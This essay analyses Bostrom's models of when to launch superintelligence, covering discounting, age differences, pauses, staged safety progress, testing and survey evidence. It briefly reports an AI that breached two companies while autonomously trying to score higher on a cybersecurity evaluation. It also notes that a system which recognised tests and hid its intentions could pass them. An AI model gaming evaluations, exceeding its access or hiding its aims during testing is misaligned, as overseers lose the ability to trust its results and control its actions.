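Discounting the future lengthens the wait if life after the launch is no better than before, but shortens it if life becomes twice as good. In the middle column, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% adds about two years in the first case and removes about two in the second. If quality of life stays the same, a launch mainly adds years in the distant future while putting the next few at risk, and an impatient person cares most about the next few. If quality doubles, the launch also improves those early years, so waiting delays a benefit she wants soon.

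Write ρ for the discount rate and k for the number of times better life becomes. Leaving aside any decline in the value of extra years, the risk above which a short wait helps is

[m + ρ − (m1 + ρ)/k]/(m + ρ + r).

Raising ρ increases this threshold, and so favours an earlier launch, when k is greater than 1 + (m − m1)/r. With the average death rate and 10% safety progress, this holds when life after the launch is at least 23% better.

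Even an infinitely good life after launch would not justify launching immediately at every level of risk, because a better life also makes surviving the launch more important. As k grows, the risk threshold for launching immediately approaches (m + ρ)/(m + ρ + r), which is 34% with 3% discounting and 10% safety progress. Someone facing a 50% risk should still wait 3.6 years.

For young people, impatience and the expectation of a better life together matter more than the death rate. If a thirty-year-old American discounts the future at 3% a year and expects life to become twice as good, her threshold rises from 0.7% to 12%, and her best wait at a 20% starting risk falls from 19 years to just under five. If she expects life to become ten times as good, her threshold is 21%, so at the same starting risk she should launch at once. Without discounting, a tenfold improvement would raise her threshold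 to only 1.3%.

A young person's case for an early launch depends largely on impatience, which is a questionable guide to self-interest. Her life at seventy will be as real to her then as her life is now. If she gives her later years as much weight as her present ones, she should be willing to wait much longer for a safer launch.

### How averse to risk are people?

Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the results. This holds for the values he tests, but they may be too low for a decision of this kind. With the risk-aversion parameter γ at 0.26, a person would accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of doubling her remaining life. At 0.35, she would still accept a 36% chance of death. Bostrom expects few people to take such a gamble at even odds, and many would surely refuse it at these odds too.

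Haggstrom guessed that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of death in exchange for living to a thousand. For someone with 40 ordinary years left and no discounting, refusing would require a γ above 0.99. If γ is exactly one, the formula becomes a logarithm, and no number of extra years can compensate for any chance of having no years left. Real attitudes probably lie between Haggstrom's guess and the health economists' estimates, and applying either to lives of many centuries is a large extrapolation.

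### Conflicts over the date

People with different death rates and hopes will want different dates, even if they agree about the danger. With a 20% starting risk and 10% safety progress, an immediate launch gives Americans over about seventy-four their highest life expectancy, while younger Americans can expect to live longer if the launch is delayed. The next table shows the chance of living to the launch and surviving it, again using US death rates.

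| Length of wait | Age 30 now | Age 65 now | Age 80 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 years | 87% | 82% | 65% |
| 10 years | 91% | 77% | 39% |
| 20 years | 93% | 50% | 3% |

A 20-year wait is close to ideal for the thirty-year-old, but the eighty-year-old would almost certainly die before it ended. The wait would have to last about 39 years before the thirty-year-old's chance fell back to the 80% she would have had with an immediate launch. She can therefore support long delays while sacrificing almost nothing herself, which is a reason to be wary of leaving the decision to people like her.

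Illness has the same effect as old age, since a sick person of thirty may have the death rate of a healthy person of eighty. People whose lives are hard now, because of poverty or misery, have less to lose in a bad launch and could gain more from a good one. Bostrom points out that the poor also tend to die sooner. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The poorest countries have younger populations, which narrows but does not close the gap in average years remaining.

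What people say they want may not reflect these differences in interest. An old person may think AI is more dangerous than a young person does, and a poor person may doubt that the new medicine would reach her.

### Priority to the worse off

Adding up everyone's expected years counts a year the same whoever receives it. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that their view favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor gain most from it, and the old and the sick are least able to wait for better odds.

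Suppose the choice affects one eighty-year-old and five thirty-year-olds, with the chances in the table above. A ten-year wait lowers the eighty-year-old's chance by 41 percentage points and raises each thirty-year-old's by 11, for a total gain of about 57 among the five. If everyone counts equally, they should wait. If the eighty-year-old's interests count double because she is worse off, her loss becomes 81, and an immediate launch is better.

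She is not obviously worse off, however, because although she has fewer years left, she has already had eighty. Bostrom denies that the years someone has already lived are a reason to give them less priority. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at thirty, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to fifty. The ten-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to the drug merely because he has lived less.

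He finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans, which gives the two patients equal claims. If life expectancy in rich countries keeps rising as it has recently, he expects this measure to favour people around eighty there, because today's young will benefit from decades of medical progress. That depends heavily on the forecast, since at the death rates in the Social Security Administration's table, an American aged thirty can expect to die at about eighty, and one aged eighty at about eighty-nine. Medical progress would have to add more than nine years to the younger person's life before the older one counted as worse off.

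Bostrom ranks people by how they would fare without superintelligence, but a prioritarian could instead rank them by how their lives actually turn out. The worst off would then include children killed at five or ten by a failed launch, and preventing those deaths would deserve extra weight. Priority to the worse off could therefore favour a longer wait. Bostrom recognises in a reply to a reader that some egalitarians care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

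### Are seventy years enough?

Some people think that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life, and that further years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. It resembles the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which gives priority to patients who have not yet had a normal lifespan. But if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years, while the full cup view would still consider a life full at about seventy.

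If only the years before seventy count, most young people in rich countries have little to gain from a launch. At US death rates, a thirty-year-old can expect to live about 37.4 of the 40 years before her seventieth birthday, and a good launch would raise that to 39.4. Even if the alternative were no launch at all, she should refuse any catastrophe risk above about 5%, whereas the limit would be 96% if all her years counted. Someone over seventy would have almost nothing at stake except her quality of life. The full cup view therefore favours a much later launch, both because people have less to gain and because it gives the interests of the young more weight.

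Bostrom replies that the view confuses age with the problems that usually come with it. Many old people are ill, lonely or in pain, and have little to look forward to, so more years like that may understandably have limited appeal. A good launch would restore their health and let their friends and families live on too. It is hard to see why a healthy person with plans for the next decade should stop valuing it because she has turned seventy. Someone might still reasonably doubt that her nine-hundredth year would be worth as much as her ninetieth, but diminishing value does not imply a limit at seventy.

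He also cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over by Tsevat, Dawson, Wu and colleagues (1998). More than two-thirds of the patients would have given up at most a month of life, if they had a year left, to spend the rest in excellent health. People making decisions on their behalf underestimated this reluctance, and patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less time. This is good evidence that many very old people want to go on living, even in poor health.

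But the same answers weaken the claim that the old and sick have little to lose. A patient who would give up no more than one month in twelve for excellent health values her present life at least eleven-twelfths as much as a healthy one. For her, perfect health alone would make life at most 9% better, far short of the doubling in Bostrom's tables. She still has a strong reason to want an early launch because she is likely to die soon, even though she values her present life highly.

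## Whether waiting makes the singularity safer

Every case for waiting so far rests on the assumption that catastrophe risk falls by a fixed percentage each year. If the risk doesn't fall, waiting doesn't make the launch any safer, and more people die of other causes before it happens. A delay can lower the risk only if people use the time to make AI safer, and whether they do depends partly on why the launch is late.

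### Late by choice and late by accident

A singularity can be late without anyone having delayed it. Issawiki's notes list several reasons why it might be more than 200 years away, and they point to different levels of risk:

- AI may turn out to be much harder to build than people thought. If making it safe is harder still, people may be unable to do so without first raising their own intelligence.
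- Universities and companies may stagnate. People who cannot keep research going are probably bad at cooperating too, which is a poor sign for safety.
- People may cooperate well enough to slow AI down on purpose, which is a good sign.

Each case would allow more time for safety work, but would also bring far more computing power and other new technology. Rice therefore finds the risk of such a late launch hard to estimate.

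Yudkowsky and Soares seem to take the first possibility seriously. Bostrom notes that they want an indefinite ban but appear to favour building superintelligence eventually, with help from a team of genetically engineered geniuses. Those geniuses would first have to be born and grow up, and many people now alive would die in the meantime.

A late launch can be a sign of lower risk even if delay does nothing to reduce that risk. Suppose that careful societies launch late with a 10% risk, careless ones launch early with a 40% risk, and neither risk changes with time. Late launches would be safer on average, but forcing a careless society to wait would leave its risk at 40% while its old people died. Someone deciding whether to support a delay needs to know how the extra years would change the risk.

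### The price of waiting for humanity

For one person, the price of waiting is her own chance of dying first. Binder's 2021 model works out the price for humanity as a whole. Write b for the yearly chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity before the launch. If the launch happens after t years with catastrophe risk p, humanity's chance of a long future is

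e^(−b·t) × (1 − p).

Waiting a little longer helps as long as safety work removes more risk (r × p) than the other dangers add (b × (1 − p)). Humanity should therefore launch when the risk has fallen to

p* = b/(b + r).

If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and safety work cuts the risk from launching by 10% a year, humanity should launch when that risk falls to about 0.9%. Starting from a 20% risk, this would take 29 years. From the same starting point, a government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would wait eight years, until the risk was about 9%. Bostrom's average person, with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying, would wait eight months.

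Binder concluded from gaps like these that spreading a new safety technique could make a catastrophe more likely. The technique might cut the risk enough for a selfish actor to launch sooner, but not enough for the launch to be good for humanity.

### Safety progress in stages

Binder's example and Bostrom's first timing model use a constant rate of safety progress. In a later model, Bostrom makes the rate depend on whether researchers have a system capable enough to launch.

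Before such a system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones and develop methods that they hope will carry over. Progress is moderate because they do not know the final design. Once they have the system, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for failures, and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at this point, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by a slowdown as researchers solve the easier problems.

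In one version of the model, safety work reduces the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after a capable system exists, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. A 50% risk would fall to 35% in under four months and to 26% a year later. Over the next five years, it would fall only to 20%.

The table shows the best pause between having a capable system and launching it. In the second and third rows, safety progress is 5% a year until the system exists. Bostrom keeps the average death rate of 2.5% and assumes that people discount the future at 3% a year and are somewhat averse to risk.

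| Years until a capable system exists | Best pause if today's risk is 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 9 months | 1.3 years | 5 years |
| 10 | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The same few pause lengths keep appearing because safety progress in Bostrom's model slows abruptly after 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years. By the simple stopping rule, a pause is worthwhile at any risk above about 8% while progress is 25% a year, but only above 32% once it drops to 5%. Many pauses therefore end exactly when the rate drops. The lengths depend on rates that Bostrom chose for illustration, and nobody has yet been able to study a superintelligence. The general pattern is more believable than the numbers, since engineers usually learn more about a machine when they can test it.

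The short pauses also depend on the 2.5% death rate and on discounting. At US death rates and without discounting, a thirty-year-old facing a 50% risk in the first row should wait about twenty years instead of 1.3. Even 2% safety progress a year is worth waiting for if you are very unlikely to die that year.

### Letting the evidence decide

In the models so far, the decision-maker knows how dangerous the system is. Bostrom drops this assumption in a further model, where the risk when a capable system first exists is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk. A dangerous system is more likely to fail the test, so researchers lower their estimate of the risk after a pass and raise it after a failure.

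When the system can be tested, the best plan is to launch early if it keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. With the rates given above and a capable system available now, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true risk starts at 1% and 8.9 years if it starts at 99%.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. In this case, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If the five-year stage has 10% safety progress instead of 5%, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing makes people better off in both cases because they wait less when the system is safe and longer when it is dangerous.

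This works only if the tests are informative. A system that recognised a test and hid its intentions could pass repeatedly, and the rule would then lead people to launch it early. Bostrom adds that decision-makers must be willing and able to act on the results. Testing would not help a company that would launch whatever the results were.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

If researchers learn fastest once they have a capable system, it may be worth getting one sooner and pausing then. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability, then being ready to slow down before full deployment.

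Suppose that today's risk is 50%, a capable system is ten years away, and safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. At the normal pace, people would pause for 1.3 years once they had the system and launch 11.3 years from now, at a risk of 16%. If they could have the system immediately, in Bostrom's model they would do better to take it and launch after the same pause, even though the risk would be 26%. At the death rate he assumes, the average person's chance of surviving to enjoy a good launch would be 72% instead of 64%.

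By contrast, a thirty-year-old at US death rates has a better chance with the slow approach, about 82% compared with 74% with the fast one. Hurrying towards the capability therefore helps the old but makes the young less safe, which leaves the young worse off unless they are impatient for a better life.

The plan to move quickly and pause at the last moment depends on being able to stop. Bostrom describes a developer that is ahead of its rivals and uses its lead to take extra precautions. He likes this kind of pause because it needs no new enforcement authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the lead at only a few months. That might be long enough for the first burst of safety progress, but a pause of 1.3 years would probably need other developers to agree.

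The model also places all the catastrophe risk at launch, as if studying the system beforehand were safe. A 2026 incident shows why it might not be. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a breach of the AI companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs in an "autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the breach had forced his company to pause its model training. A more capable system could do much more damage during testing, and a longer pause before launch would give it more opportunities to do so.

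The world outside the laboratory may also become more dangerous at that stage. Bostrom mentions new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones and war between states competing over AI. If the death rate doubled once capable systems existed, the best pause at a 20% risk in the first row of the table would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months.

### How a pause could go wrong

Trying to delay the launch could also raise the risk, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to accept one later. Badly designed rules may produce paperwork that crowds out safety work. AI development may move underground or to less careful developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security may push development into the military, with more destructive uses and less public oversight.

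A reader who favours a pause dismissed most of the list as "strawmen". The reader conceded that a pause in 2023 might have been too early, but thought one in 2026 probably would not be. Many of the other items describe a pause that failed because AI development continued somewhere else, so they are not arguments against a pause that works.

The reply is fair, but people can only attempt a pause, and the attempt may fail. Suppose a successful pause would cut the catastrophe risk from 20% to 10%, and a failed one would raise it to 25%. Leaving aside deaths during the wait, attempting the pause lowers the risk only if its chance of success is above one in three. Whether a proposal is that likely to succeed depends on its details, especially who must join and how inspectors would catch cheats.

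Bostrom worries that a system of control strong enough to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. The same reader answers that countries already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a global dictatorship, and that large data centres are no harder to control. This argument is more convincing for a short pause than for a long one. If hardware and algorithms kept improving, people might eventually be able to run dangerous systems on ordinary computers, and inspectors would then have to monitor far more than a few large data centres.

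Such improvements could also make the end of a pause dangerous. If the price of computing halved every two to three years, the same money would buy 10 to 32 times as much after a decade. Developers could then leap suddenly to much more powerful systems, with no chance to learn from the weaker ones in between. The reader answers that a proper pause would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms. That would avoid the leap, but it would require much more than stopping a few companies from training new models.

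If a pause never ended, people now alive would lose their chance of a good launch altogether. The record of past pauses is mixed. In 1974, biologists agreed to a moratorium on some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and they replaced it with safety guidelines the following year. Germany ordered a three-month shutdown of its oldest nuclear plants in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, but never restarted them. It closed its last reactors in 2023.

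The reader would lift an AI pause when the world agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. That condition might protect future generations, but a sixty-year-old could easily die before it was met. She has more reason to support a pause that ends on a fixed date or when AI meets a clear safety standard. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were level in AI development, they might both suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

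### Can people keep postponing forever?

Even with a fixed end date, people might extend the pause when the date arrived, like Bostrom's swimmer hesitating at the edge of the cold water. The swimmer's reluctance is an example of hyperbolic discounting, in which an event loses importance steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows, rather than by the same percentage each year. One common formula divides an event's value by 1 + D, where D is the number of years until it happens.

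Suppose the danger and fear of a launch count as a loss of 10 on the day, and its benefits as a gain of 30 four years later. Ten years before the launch, the loss weighs 10/11, or 0.9, and the gain weighs 30/15, or 2, so the launch looks worthwhile. On the day, the loss weighs the full 10 and the gain only 30/5, or 6, so people refuse. A launch two years later still looks worthwhile, because its loss weighs 3.3 and its gain 4.3, so they set a new date and refuse again when it comes. With ordinary discounting, the ratio of loss to gain would stay the same as the day approached, so people would not change their minds.

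Bostrom's other route to endless postponement, in which new decision-makers keep replacing the old ones, is less of a threat if safety work continues. Suppose that US death rates apply and that the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. A single group of fifty-year-olds would wait about ten years, becoming less patient as they aged. A committee whose members were replaced to keep their age at about fifty would wait about 18 years, until the risk reached 3%. Only people as healthy as twenty-year-olds, who did not age and did not expect a better life after the singularity, would wait forever. The committee's longer wait would still be bad for anyone much older than fifty.

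### The debate over slowing AI in 2026

In 2026, leading AI companies began to support a slower pace. In June, Anthropic said that the world would benefit from a way to slow or temporarily halt the development of the most advanced AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. According to the statement, the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that the world still lacks the technical and political means to slow all the leading developers together. One signatory warned that a slowdown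 could make things worse if implemented badly, a concern Bostrom shares.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He knows first-hand the harm delay can do, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Even so, he wants to use some of that time for safety, and expects progress to seem fast anyway.

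His argument exposes a weakness in the timing models, which assume that safety work progresses during any wait. If developers use the same years to build more powerful systems, the risk may stay the same or rise. The risk depends on how fast safety work advances compared with the systems it has to control. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train and examine their systems and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong.

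The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Obstacles remain, including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump, according to Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, so each has a reason to continue even if all would prefer to slow down together.

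Some critics also distrust the people making the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning. If a slowdown only protected the leading company's position, a person hoping to gain from the delay could wait extra years for a launch that was no safer.

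Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported that by December OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on measuring but still not on the limit at which to stop. Bostrom's testing model needs both, because a test result can delay a launch only if someone has decided which results are bad enough to justify a delay.

Amodei would support a pause only if it were global and verifiable and included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). He doubts that such an agreement would last. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he prefers broader ways of slowing AI worldwide, including national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

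Measures like these slow the approach to a capable system, which Bostrom would rather hurry through. But if companies are close to automating AI research, today's systems may already be similar enough to the dangerous ones for researchers to learn a great deal from them. Slowing down now would then provide some of the productive time that Bostrom wants to save until a capable system exists. If superintelligence will need a very different design, much of the safety work done on today's systems may not apply to it, and delay would harm the old and the sick while doing little to protect anyone.

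## What self-interest leaves out

The models of delay count the years a person can expect to live, sometimes adjusted for how good those years are. Most people also want things that this count leaves out. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who commented on Bostrom's paper, gave three examples: people want their children to be happy, they want the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand.

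Whether such wishes belong to self-interest depends on what makes a life go well. On one theory, only a person's experiences count. On another, her life goes better if her wishes come true, even if she never finds out. Suppose a woman dies hoping that her grandchildren will flourish, and a failed launch kills them a year later. The launch harmed her on the second theory but not on the first. Someone who thinks only existing people matter can therefore still regard extinction as much worse than eight billion early deaths, if enough existing people want humanity to continue.

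Bostrom replied to Kulveit that his own analysis is deliberately partial. He thinks the person-affecting view might be one of the theories represented in a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories share the decision, but he does not endorse it as the whole truth. On living in an intelligible world, he points out that most people already cannot explain how their devices work, and that AI could explain things better. That should satisfy someone who dislikes being ignorant, but it may not satisfy someone who wants humans to keep running the world.

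He left for a later paper the wish that the world should not end. This is a large omission, because that wish conflicts with an early launch more directly than any other.

### Children and parents

Bostrom does discuss concern for family. He notes that a grandparent may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out.

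People's concerns for others may cancel out in the total if the young and the old have equally many people who care about them, but they don't cancel out within each person. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and use the same US death rates as earlier. An eighty-year-old who cares only about herself wants an immediate launch. If she cares about each of her three thirty-year-old grandchildren as much as herself, she should prefer to wait, because an immediate launch saves 3.20 of the four of them on average and a launch in five years saves 3.26.

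One of those grandchildren, thinking only of himself, would wait about twenty years. But if he cares about his two sixty-five-year-old parents as much as himself, an immediate launch saves 2.40 of the three on average, a five-year wait saves 2.51, and a twenty-year wait saves 1.93. When they take their family into account, he and his grandmother prefer roughly the same date, so the conflict between old and young is less severe than their separate interests suggest.

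Nothing offsets concern for children who are not yet born. A thirty-year-old who hopes to start a family has her own reason to want a safer launch, even if her future children have no claims themselves.

### Would earlier generations have gambled?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the person-affecting view itself. He compared it to the outlook of someone who does not want to die and does not mind killing others to avoid it. The comparison is unfair because the view gives equal weight to every living person's interests. His better argument is that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

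The now-or-never model partly supports him. For people with 30 years left, a gamble that gives them 1,400 years if it succeeds and causes extinction if it fails would raise life expectancy if the chance of success were above about 2%. If success gave them a million years, a chance of one in 30,000 would be enough. If every generation followed a rule that recommends such gambles, one of the gambles would eventually fail.

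Bostrom answered that real governments come closer to benefiting their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. They spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for people alive now, and they leave debts to later generations. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death.

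Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, took Bostrom's side. He argued that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future: birth rates are falling, politics is mostly about the living, and people keep choosing cheap fossil fuel over protecting the climate. He also cited a survey in which most people did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad.

### What the surveys found

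In that survey, reported in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked only those who gave this ranking which step was worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to 100%. Someone who cares mainly about the victims should choose the first step, and someone who cares mainly about humanity's future should choose the second.

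| What respondents read | Britons choosing the second step | Americans choosing the second step |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

Barnett reported the first result correctly, but the last row weakens his use of it. The case for hurrying depends on the hope that a good launch will lead to a wonderful future. People who share that hope are closer to the respondents in the last row, most of whom thought losing the future was worse than losing 80% of the living. The sterilisation results do not settle Habryka's example, since people who chose the first step may have thought both outcomes were terrible.

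More recent surveys suggest that concern for humanity's survival is widespread but limited. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two-thirds of Americans and 70% of Chinese respondents thought extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. Yet when Americans ranked eight social goals, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the risk of extinction this century at 5% and thought it would have to reach 30% before prevention became society's highest priority.

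People also do not seem to want as many future lives as possible. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes a small unpublished survey of 198 Britons, in which 69% chose a population of 2 million people living to 100 over one of 64 million living to 75, even though the larger population would have 24 times as many years of life in total. The preference for fewer, longer lives began to reverse at around 150 years.

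Most people care about more than just the living, but few would give up everything for the sake of the unborn, so neither side describes ordinary values quite correctly. None of these surveys asked people how much of their own lives they would risk.

### Barnett's exchange rate

In a longer essay, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) disputes that an AI takeover would destroy the long-term future. He argues that an asteroid could leave a dead planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of their own. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement, terrible for the eight billion people it would kill but not the loss of all future value. This argument has some force against the impersonal view if the AI systems would have lives worth living, but it gives no comfort to a parent who wants her own descendants to exist.

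Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Arithmetic supports both judgements if only existing people count. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save about 80 million of them on average, roughly the number who die in fifteen months at 62 million deaths a year. The one-year delay would therefore save 800 million lives on average and lose 62 million. The ten-year delay would save 80 million and lose about 620 million (Barnett says nearly a billion).

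### Giving up a tenth of one's life expectancy

Someone who cares about future generations can be more patient. The reader who reprogrammed Bostrom's timing model found that, with a 20% risk and 10% safety progress, people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008.

The wait reduces the risk that humanity won't survive the launch from 18.6% to about 6%. In every case in Bostrom's main table, the same sacrifice delays the launch by at least four years, and in many cases by ten to twenty. People willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case. If the initial risk was 20% or less, they could still expect more than 550 years of life.

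The sacrifice in these numbers is small as a share of a very long life, but the method sets its size before considering what the delay would achieve. If safety work made no progress, people would give up a tenth of their lives for nothing, as the reader acknowledged.

Another approach is to assign a value to humanity's survival and then calculate the best launch date. Suppose an average person values it as much as 1,400 years of her own life, which is what she would gain from living to a good launch. Adding that value to her expected years moves the best date from eight months away to about seven years away, and lowers her life expectancy by about 5%. If she values humanity's survival only a tenth as much, the best date is about 17 months away. For the full 11-year wait to be best, she would have to value it at about 2,600 years of her own life, because by then another year of waiting lowers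 her life expectancy by 17 years and reduces the risk by less than one percentage point.

So only quite strong concern for the future justifies the reader's date, but moderate concern is enough to rule out Bostrom's. All these figures use the model's 2.5% death rate. A healthy thirty-year-old would wait much longer for her own sake, so she needs no altruism to reach the same dates.

### Two deals

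The same reader attacked the 97% figure from the now-or-never model by comparing two deals:

- In the first deal, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for another 1,400 years on average.
- In the second deal, 97% of people certainly die, and the other 3% live for another 1,400 years on average.

If a random draw picks the survivors, each person has the same prospects under either deal, including a life expectancy of 42 years. The second deal would leave about 240 million people, roughly as many as lived two thousand years ago, and they could rebuild. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore think the first deal worse. Nearly everyone would find the second deal monstrous, so the reader concludes that a launch at 97% risk would be even more monstrous.

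Some differences between the deals are easy to remove. For example, a survivor of the second deal might lose everyone she loved, so the reader has the draw select whole groups of family and friends. The argument also applies at lower risks. It implies that launching at a 32% risk, which is sometimes optimal in the timing model, would be at least as bad as killing 32% of humanity to give the rest long lives.

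Bostrom is right that the 97% figure is not an acceptable level of risk, but he thereby concedes that higher life expectancy alone does not justify a launch. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are the same.

This is a real weakness in the comparison, because some of the horror of the second deal comes from imagining people carrying out the killing. But the reader could change the deal again so that nobody selects or shoots the victims. Suppose switching on the machine releases a deadly gas to which 3% of people are immune, and the machine's makers know this. They would not be murderers in the ordinary sense, but few people would think they were merely allowing progress to continue.

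The argument is weaker when the risk is small. Societies accept some technologies that are certain to kill people, such as cars, which kill more than a million a year. A launch that killed one person in 10,000 would cause 800,000 deaths, but it might be defensible if it ended ageing for everyone else. The two deals show that a launch can be wrong even if it raises everyone's life expectancy, but not at what level of risk it becomes wrong.

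### Fates worse than death

In Bostrom's models, a launch either kills people or gives them long, healthy lives. One commenter thought the models left out an outcome worse than death, in which large numbers of people are trapped in permanent servitude. This could happen if a few powerful people made AI obey them and used it to dominate everyone else.

Another commenter replied that masters would have no economic use for slaves once machines did every job better. The first answered that powerful people also enjoy dominance for its own sake. A third imagined a ruler who gives everyone eternal life in luxury but has them brainwashed into gratitude, an outcome that would count as a complete success in Bostrom's models.

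Even a small chance that a bad launch leaves people alive in misery instead of killing them can change the best launch date. Suppose this happens in one bad launch in ten, that the misery lasts as long as the good life would have, and that each year of it is ten times as bad as a good year is good. A bad launch is then, on average, as far below death as a good launch is above it, so the loss from failure is twice as large as before. With a 20% risk and 10% safety progress, the best wait grows from eight months to a little over seven years.

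The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how likely such outcomes are. But they are hard to dismiss as too exotic for the analysis, which is what one commenter thought Bostrom had done. Another commenter pointed out that fates worse than death happen every day, and that the medicine in Bostrom's good outcome could also keep a victim alive indefinitely.

The calculation also assumes that safety work reduces the chance of misery as fast as the chance of death. Technical work that makes AI obey its owners might raise the chance of misery if the owners are tyrants. A person who fears domination more than extinction has reason to wait for better political safeguards, but extra years of technical research may not provide them.

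Unequal access to treatment is a milder version of the same problem. Everyone would face the danger of the launch, whether or not they benefited. If only billionaires received the new medicine, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours. In a 2013 survey of 2,012 Americans, 79% said everyone should be able to get life-extending treatments, but two-thirds thought only the wealthy would (Nature World News, 2013).

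### Who wants a very long life?

One of Bostrom's readers doubted that most people want what a good launch would offer. He observed that societies put almost no effort into achieving very long lives and tend to see the wish for them as a neurosis of the selfish rich.

The 2013 Pew Research Center survey gives him some support. It found that 51% of Americans thought treatments that let the average person live to at least 120 would be bad for society, while 41% thought they would be good. According to HuffPost's *Radical Life Extension, Anti-Aging Prospects Draw Wary Response*, 56% said they would not take such treatments themselves, though more than two-thirds thought most other people would. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years. *To Live or Die* summarises a study of 715 students in Austria, Norway, Poland and Russia, in which only about a quarter wanted to live to 100 or beyond.

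Many more people say they want very long lives when researchers promise good health. *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (Donner, Fortney and colleagues, 2016) argues that earlier surveys found little interest in long lives because they did not specify good health. According to *Bridging expectations and science*, a review of longevity research, 80% of the respondents in that study wanted to live past 120 and 53% wanted to live indefinitely if they were guaranteed lasting physical and mental health. Without the guarantee, 65% preferred to stop at 85.

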